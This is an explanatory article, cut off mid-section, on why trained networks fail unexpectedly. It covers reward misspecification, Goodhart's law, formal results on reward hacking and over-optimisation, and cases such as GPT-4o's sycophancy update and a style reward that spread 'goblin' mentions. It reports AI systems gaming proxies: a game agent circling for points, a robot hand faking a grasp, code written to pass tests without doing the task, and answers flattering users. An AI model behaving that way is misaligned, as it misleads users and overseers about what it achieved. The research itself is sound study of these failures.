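# Why trained neural networks fail unexpectedly: misspecified rewards, shortcuts and unreliability

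## How training shapes a network and where failures enter

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training, on examples or by trial and error, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Such networks now classify medical images, play games, translate text and hold conversations. Some score well throughout training and testing, then fail in ways their makers did not foresee. Researchers have several explanations for these failures, and two cases show what the failures look like.

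OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled indefinitely in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one of which had a much higher rate of pneumonia in its scans. The network did well on new X-rays from those two systems but worse on X-rays from a third, probably because it had learned in part to tell which hospital a scan came from.

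Both failures came from training, and a search of either program's code would have found no mistake.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Without this function, many layers could do no more than a single layer can. The first layer receives the input, which for an X-ray is the brightness of each pixel. The last layer gives the output, here a probability that the scan shows pneumonia. In image networks, early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces, according to the *International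 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These detectors form as the weights change, without anyone programming them. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had almost seven million of these adjustable numbers.

A training program improves a network's weights using the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. The loss is a number computed from the network's output and the correct answer, and it is small when the two are close. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If a scan shows pneumonia, a network that gave pneumonia a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that scan, and one that gave it a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. The average loss over all the training scans measures how wrong the network is on the whole set.

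Gradient descent is the method that brings this number down. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The program then moves the weight a small step in the downhill direction:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose a toy network has one weight *w* and outputs *w* times its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope is −16, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves from 1 to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss has fallen to 0.64. Real training repeats this step many times, adjusting millions of weights at once and using a small batch of examples each time. Zech and colleagues began with a learning rate of 0.01 and divided it by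 10 after any full pass through the data that brought no improvement on a separate set of images.

Training adjusts each weight only to lower the loss on the examples at hand, and nothing in the procedure refers to lungs or disease.

### Right answers and rewards

Supervised learning is training on examples paired with right answers, called labels, which someone or something has to supply. For the two hospital systems whose data trained the pneumonia network, software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' written reports, so most of the "right answers" were based on the reports rather than directly on the patients.

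Reinforcement learning is used for tasks where nobody can list the right answers but the results can be scored. The network acts, its surroundings change, and a program returns a number called the reward, which training tries to make as large as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this loop with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule it uses to choose an action is called its policy. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds of trial and error, the policy settles on heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone, because doing so earns more reward.

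In symbols, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward at the first step, *r*₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. When the policy is a neural network, the update works much as before. The training program lets the network act, compares the reward with what is usual, and shifts the weights so that the actions that led to an above-average reward become more probable.

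The thermostat's reward has no term for the fuel bill or for wear on the heater. A policy that switches the heater on and off every second therefore gets the same reward as one that switches it less often, as long as both keep the room in range. A designer who cared about the heater would have to add a term for wear to the reward.

Supervised learning trains a network towards answers that somebody supplied, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. Reinforcement learning will therefore strengthen any behaviour the network finds by trial and error that earns reward, even if nobody demonstrated it, as happened with the boat and the lagoon.

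### How a language model is made

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, go through both kinds of training in stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is again −ln *p*, where *p* is now the probability the network gave to the token that did come next, so the text itself provides the labels. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

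Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It added George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and fragments of what looked like web pages. That is a sensible continuation if the model is judged by how closely its output resembles text on the internet.

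Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Developers train the base model further on examples of the behaviour they want, typically questions with good answers, until it responds in that form. This takes far less data than pretraining. According to Lambert, the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, needs about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million.

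Training on examples of good answers has limits, because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters would choose. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores each complete answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. At this stage, the reward model's predictions replace the raters' own judgements, and Lambert calls that signal "at best a proxy objective".

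On some tasks, a program can judge the model's output. For a sum, it compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for software, it runs the code against a set of tests. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes reinforcement learning that uses a learned judge from the kind that uses a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the last stage of training, produced the "reasoning" models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This stage was small at first. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous, used about 147,000 hours of chip time for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning's share has grown since. Developers also mix and repeat the stages. R1, for example,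 went through reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning again.

A single chatbot may therefore have been trained on four different scores: similarity to internet text, similarity to chosen examples, a reward model's rating, and a checking program's result. Output that scores well on any of these is often useful or correct, but not always.

### Why nobody writes the behaviour down

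The people who build a network design its architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect), write the loss or the reward, and assemble the data or the game it trains on. Training does the rest by keeping whatever scores well. The rule that the finished network follows exists only as millions or billions of weights, and nobody can read it from them the way a programmer reads code. Keller and Eisenmann point out how odd it is that engineers completely understand the chips and the matrix multiplications, yet fail to predict much of what a large language model does from its objective, data and architecture.

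This matters because more than one rule can usually score well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small example in which a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. A network could therefore classify every training picture correctly by shape, by counting white pixels or by position. A person would use shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures with the positions changed. Nothing in the training pictures indicated which rule was intended.

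### What a test can catch

The standard way for developers to check a network is to hold back part of the data before training and measure the network's performance on it at the end. Zech and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the patients from their two training hospital systems to training, 10% to tuning (decisions such as when to stop training) and 20% to the final test, with no patient in more than one group. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that it uses fresh examples from the same source as the training data. Much of the literature calls it an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed".

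Testing on held-back scans is a very good way to detect one fault, which statisticians call overfitting. A network with millions of weights can memorise much of its training data, and a memorised answer is of no use on a new patient. The pneumonia network did not overfit in this sense, because its makers stopped training when results on the tuning scans stopped improving.

The test cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on everything the source contains. In the star-and-moon example, the held-back pictures had the same layout as the training pictures, so a network that went by position passed easily. The rules give different answers only under distribution shift, when the data a network is used on differ from the data it was trained on. The new data might come from a different hospital or a new kind of scanner, or show the moon in a different corner.

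A failure is unexpected here if it did not show up in the in-distribution test. Developers know how to look for overfitting and usually find it before release, so it is rarely unexpected. The X-ray network's weakness became visible only when somebody tested it on scans from elsewhere. The boat is a slightly different case, because the same score was used to train the program and to judge it. OpenAI had even included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill, assuming that points would reflect racing, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the program was an excellent racer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for a similar problem across today's general-purpose systems, whose results on pre-release tests do not reliably show how they will perform in real use.

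### Where failures enter

Failures that get past the test can enter at five places.

- The score. The loss or reward is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and some behaviour earns a high score without achieving the aim.
- The features in the data. Some property of the examples goes along with the right answer without being what the task is about, and the network comes to depend on it.
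- The inputs met in use. These differ from the training examples, at times by less than a person would notice, and the output changes when it should not.
- The choice among rules that fit equally well. Training settles on one of them, and the designers learn which only when conditions change.
- Variation from run to run. A system can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on the next, while its average score looks good.

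A single failure can involve more than one of these places. In the X-ray case, the hospital was a misleading feature in the data, and it caused errors when the X-rays came from somewhere new. It still helps to distinguish the places, because a fix at one may do nothing at another. The pneumonia network's loss was ordinary, so a better reward would not have helped, and more X-rays from the same two hospital systems would have contained the same misleading feature.

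## Why optimising an imperfect reward goes wrong

OpenAI's circling boat in CoastRunners scored highly without racing well. Points had seemed a fair measure of racing because a boat that follows the course hits targets on the way. The points were the proxy reward, the measurable stand-in that training maximises. Racing well was the true reward, meaning what the designers wanted. Researchers call it reward misspecification when a proxy ranks some behaviours differently from the true reward, and reward hacking, or specification gaming, when a system scores highly on the proxy through behaviour its designers did not want.

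In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a long list of such cases under the title *Specification gaming*. In one, a robot hand had to grasp a ball, and its reward came from a model of how people judged its attempts on camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an older case. In 2002, researchers used a program that imitates natural selection to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program rewarded circuits for their output, and it arrived at one that had no oscillator of its own but picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers. The reward was at fault in these cases, but a network can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, for other reasons.

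The pattern is older than machine learning. Skalse and colleagues also mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the ratings. Economists call the general rule Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In this form, the law can't be used to predict which measures will fail, or how soon.

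### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

proxy return of B > proxy return of A, but true return of B < true return of A.

A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, where B scores higher than A on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A change from A to B then looks like progress during training but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

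Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as cleaning a room is all-or-nothing. Rounding the owner's values can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more reward for the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) than for the kitchen alone.

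The proxy that leaves out the kitchen is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. If the robot switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic on a random half of the days, its average proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.5, but its average true reward falls from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with some probability), a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

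Optimising a proxy reward can lower the true return because a return is a weighted sum. It is the sum, over every situation and action, of how often the policy takes that action there multiplied by the reward for it. A policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and a reward is an arrow in that space. The return rises as the point moves in the arrow's direction. Suppose the proxy and true arrows, both scaled to length 1, differ by an angle θ within the directions in which policies can move. A small step along the difference between them (proxy arrow minus true arrow) raises the proxy return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and lowers the true return by the same amount. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of this space, so from any point inside it the step leads to another policy. The same is true within the sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies, which are also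 solid.

The policies in a finite set are separate points with gaps between them, so the arrow representing the reward can turn slightly, until two policies tie, without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, at least one useful proxy is unhackable yet ranks the policies differently from the true reward. This result offers limited reassurance about neural networks, because they usually output probabilities that training can shift by any small amount, so their possible policies do not form a finite set.

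Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A single wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come across it. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable if some policy solved climate change but left the dishes dirty. A hackable proxy may therefore work well enough in practice.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that nearly every proxy fails this test, including sensible ones. The negative of the true reward also fails it, though nobody would call that a proxy. Their own definition starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designers have in mind. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true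 reward than the base policy does.

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is short total travel time, and the proxy is average speed, which is correlated with it when people drive normally. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars waiting to join it were stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation in normal driving gave no information about that case.

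This definition explains why a proxy can look reasonable beforehand, and it sets a level below which the result counts as a failure. However, it depends heavily on the choice of base policy. In the boat race, the circling boat has hacked its reward if the base policy is a human player, but not if it is random steering, which presumably never finishes the course either. The definition also does not cover a policy that does slightly better than the base policy but far worse than a correct reward would have allowed, or one that was better earlier in training. Skalse and colleagues' test helps show whether a proxy is safe under any amount of training, while Laidlaw and colleagues' helps show whether a particular system has gone wrong.

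### Picking the best of 100

The harm an imperfect proxy does depends on the kind of error in it. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose also that each answer's quality and the reward model's error on each answer are independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and that the proxy score is their sum. The sum has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal is 2.51 on average, so the winning answer's expected proxy score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55.

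To find the quality of the winner, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a standard result. With both averages at zero,

expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Here both variances are 1, so half the winner's score, about 1.77, is quality and the other half is error. The winner is still about 1.77 better than a randomly chosen answer, although a judge without error would have found one that was 2.51 better. With 10,000 answers instead of 100, the expected proxy score rises to about 5.45 and the quality to about 2.72. As the number of answers grows, the reward model overstates the winner's quality by more, but that quality keeps rising.

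That result depends on the normal curve. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, which makes very large errors more likely than they would be under a normal curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, selecting for higher proxy scores eventually brings no gain, because the expected quality of the answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all answers as the threshold rises.

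An answer can score 10 with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or with a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, because a bell curve makes one huge deviation far less likely than two moderate ones. If the error instead follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, the second combination is about 20,000 times as likely as the first. Almost every answer with a score of 10 then has ordinary quality and a very large error.

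Even so, independent error cannot make quality worse than it was before selection, because a better answer always has a better chance of passing the threshold, so at worst selection leaves quality unchanged. Optimisation can lower quality only if the error depends on what the answer is like. Error that depends on quality can also prevent good results when its tails are light. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad answers without error and is noisy only on middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that were overrated by chance, and quality stays middling however high the score goes.

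In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant sorted Goodhart's law into four variants, which Gao and colleagues apply to reward models. The best-of-100 calculation is an example of the regressional variant, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In the extremal variant, optimisation goes beyond the range where the proxy worked. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at some length beyond any in the data. In the causal variant, the measured feature accompanies quality but does not cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, but lengthening an answer does not necessarily make it informative. In the adversarial variant, a system actively manipulates the measure, which Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do.

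### The rise and fall of true reward

As an agent trains on a proxy reward, its true reward often rises at first and then falls, sometimes abruptly, while the proxy reward keeps rising. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments, trained agents on each, and scored them on the true reward. Some proxies gave the right aims the wrong weights. Others measured the right concept in the wrong way, such as using average speed for traffic, or measured it over too small an area. Skalse and colleagues counted reward hacking in five of the nine. In some settings, the kind of behaviour changed suddenly as the networks became more capable, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

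Such a jump is plausible whenever the harmful strategy is hard to find. A weak network never discovers it, so researchers get no warning from its results. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar surprise with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running animal that researchers had studied for years. Better optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait that beat all earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. A proxy may therefore have been harmless so far only because the systems trained on it were weak.

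Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall for language models. Human judgements are expensive, so in their place the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights), which they called the gold model. Its score served as the true reward. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-*n*, the selection procedure described above, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged, or reinforcement learning, which changes them.

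To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become, then average over the outputs of the new policy. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of 100 gives about 3.6. The distance *d* is the square root of this divergence. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed two curves:

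best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strong the later decline is. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, which is the best place to stop. It returns to zero at twice that distance, and beyond that the optimised system is worse than the original. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Distances for the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement.

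Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at up to 60,000. They attribute part of α to the regressional variant and most of β to the extremal one, because simple noise like that in the best-of-100 example cannot make the true reward fall. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise any sooner, since the model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as the one with 1.2 billion. This fits poorly with the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues reported, but two sizes are too few to settle the matter, and a text model trained against a learned judge may have had no wholly new strategy to discover.

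The gold model stands in for the human judge, so the experiment also leaves out every case in which the judge is mistaken about what people want, such as the robot hand in front of the camera. Nevertheless, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well as the formula, so the results give little reason to prefer that exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the number of comparisons.

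*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a large set of experiments in small artificial worlds such as grids and trees, with pairs of true and proxy rewards at many degrees of similarity. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. This evidence from simpler settings does not support the claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this literature, that the eventual decline is "a structural guarantee".

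Karwowski and colleagues also explain the drop in true reward using the space of visit counts. In this space, the policies fill a solid with flat faces, and training moves a point through it in the direction of the proxy arrow. While the point is inside the solid, true reward also rises as long as the two arrows are less than 90° apart. When the point reaches a face, it can no longer move straight along the proxy arrow, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

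For example, a household robot has three hours to clean. Scrubbing a floor takes two hours and tidying a shelf takes one. The owner cares only about floors, but the proxy reward counts finished jobs of either kind. The robot starts out doing nothing, and training first raises the average number of both jobs equally, since that is the steepest way to increase their sum. One floor and one shelf fill the three hours. After that, the robot can finish more jobs only by giving up floors, gaining two shelves for each, so training ends with three shelves and no floors. The proxy reward goes from 0 to 2 to 3, while the true reward goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

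The owner's reward and the proxy never changed, and neither contained any noise. The proxy was a good guide while there was time to spare, but became a bad one once the two kinds of job competed for the same hours. This reversal is less likely when the angle between the arrows is smaller. It becomes more likely with more optimisation, because the faces the point meets later tend to leave less room to move in the direction of the proxy.

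### Stopping early

If true reward rises before it falls, one remedy is to stop optimising before the fall. Developers with a reliable way to measure true reward could check it at intervals and keep the best version of the model. But they use a proxy because true reward is expensive or impossible to measure, so they can check it only rarely, if at all.

Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop training without such checks, given an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy arrow and the true one. Their rule stops training as soon as the proxy's rise per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy arrow. In the household example, the angle is 45° and the length is 1.41, so the threshold is 1. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit on the first leg and by 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops training at one floor and one shelf, where true reward is highest.

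The rule prevented a drop in every experiment. Because it was based on the worst case for the true reward, it often stopped while the true reward would have kept rising. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than the designers assumed. The method suits cases where a drop would do serious harm and a mediocre result is acceptable.

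### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. The reward model learned from answers much like those the starting model writes, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The model settled closer to where it started, but at any given distance from that point, its gold score was no better than without a penalty. They warn that other training settings might give a different result.

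Kwa and colleagues found a deeper problem, which arises when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed. A policy can then behave exactly like the starting model nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. Suppose a fraction *c*/*t* of its outputs score above *t*. These add at least about *c* to the average score, however large *t* is. As *t* grows, the fraction shrinks, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero with it. The penalty is then almost zero, even though the proxy reward can be as high as one likes and the true reward is no better than at the start.

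They looked for such tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. When one model scored 16,000 answers written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A search for extreme inputs found a highest score of about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but Llama would almost never write the text that received it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out worse ones.

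If the errors had light tails and were independent of quality, true reward would keep rising as the penalty was relaxed. Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on quality, so the features a model exaggerates to raise its score also make its answers worse. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on human preferences has worked as well as it has. Capping the reward would remove heavy tails, but a cap can also misspecify the reward. For example, a share-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid the largest losses.

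Laidlaw and colleagues propose to change what the penalty measures. The usual one compares the probabilities of single actions, and small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy by this measure, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Their penalty therefore compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action. It also replaces KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows much faster when a policy does things the base policy almost never did. They proved that

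gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)),

where *r* is the correlation under the base policy and both gains are in standard deviations. With *r* = 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, for instance, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before an improvement in true reward is certain.

The table gives the median true reward in three of their simulations, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

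| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The new penalty came close to the ideal in the traffic and glucose simulations. But in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, it recovered little of what the true reward would have given. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent. In that test the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference smaller than the spread between the KL runs. These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work,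 because each comes from the best of several penalty strengths, and nobody can pick the best strength without measuring true reward.

### Fresh judgements and several judges

Developers can also improve the proxy during training by collecting new human comparisons of the model's current answers, training a new reward model on them and continuing. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* such rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round. Each further round adds less, and the error from plain noise remains. Wang and colleagues report broadly similar results from later experiments, with slower over-optimisation and diminishing returns.

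Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average score, or the lowest score so that an answer has to score well on all of them. In the best-of-100 example, averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.24, compared with 2.51 for a perfect judge. If half of each model's error variance is common to all the models, averaging four raises the expected quality only to 1.97, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.05.

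Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share much of their error, and Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as a possible weakness of their experiment. An ensemble helps least when the human judgements themselves are wrong. For example, a robot hand that blocks the camera would score well with every reward model trained on what people saw through that camera.

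## Misspecified rewards in language models

Developers train language models on several kinds of reward, including three proxies for useful work that have well-documented faults. Rewarding approval from users or another model has produced flattery. Marking final answers only as right or wrong favours confident guesses. Rewarding code that passes automatic tests has led models to write programs that pass without doing what the developer asked for.

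### Approval from users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning answers that please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests.

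OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it records only whether a user liked an answer, and people sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

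A modest change in the weights given to different rewards can make training encourage flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 higher than a frank one on user feedback and 0.2 lower on the main reward. If feedback has a weight of 0.2 and the main reward a weight of 0.8, flattery changes the total by 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10, so training discourages it. With equal weights, the change is 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05, so training encourages it. Training starts to encourage flattery once the weight on feedback passes 0.4. Several small changes could together push a model past such a point even if each had looked harmless, which fits OpenAI's statement that the changes in the update had looked beneficial individually.

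Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, a weakness it shared with the boat race in CoastRunners.

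OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to test for sycophancy and said concerns about a model's behaviour could in future block a release even when the measurements looked good. The company called its explanation an early assessment. It did not compare the model with one trained without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

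### A reward for playful writing

A year later, OpenAI traced a stranger habit to a reward for style. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which made them about 78 times as common per response as elsewhere.

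OpenAI then compared pairs of outputs the model wrote for the same task during reinforcement learning, one with a goblin or gremlin and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with the creatures higher. This resembles the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because playful writing may mention goblins, but adding a goblin does not make an answer witty or apt.

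The developers applied this reward only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. One set of weights produces all of a model's answers, so an update made under one instruction can change its behaviour under others. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples for fine-tuning, which can strengthen a habit and pass it on to later models. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

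OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it also overused these words, and OpenAI added an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool. The overuse was mostly harmless and easy to count, but it still took months to explain. A reward that slightly favoured an overconfident tone, for example, would be harder to detect because there would be no single word to search for.

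### Credit for guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers grade their models. Most tests that developers use to compare models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a confident falsehood scores the same as an admission of ignorance.

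Suppose that "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

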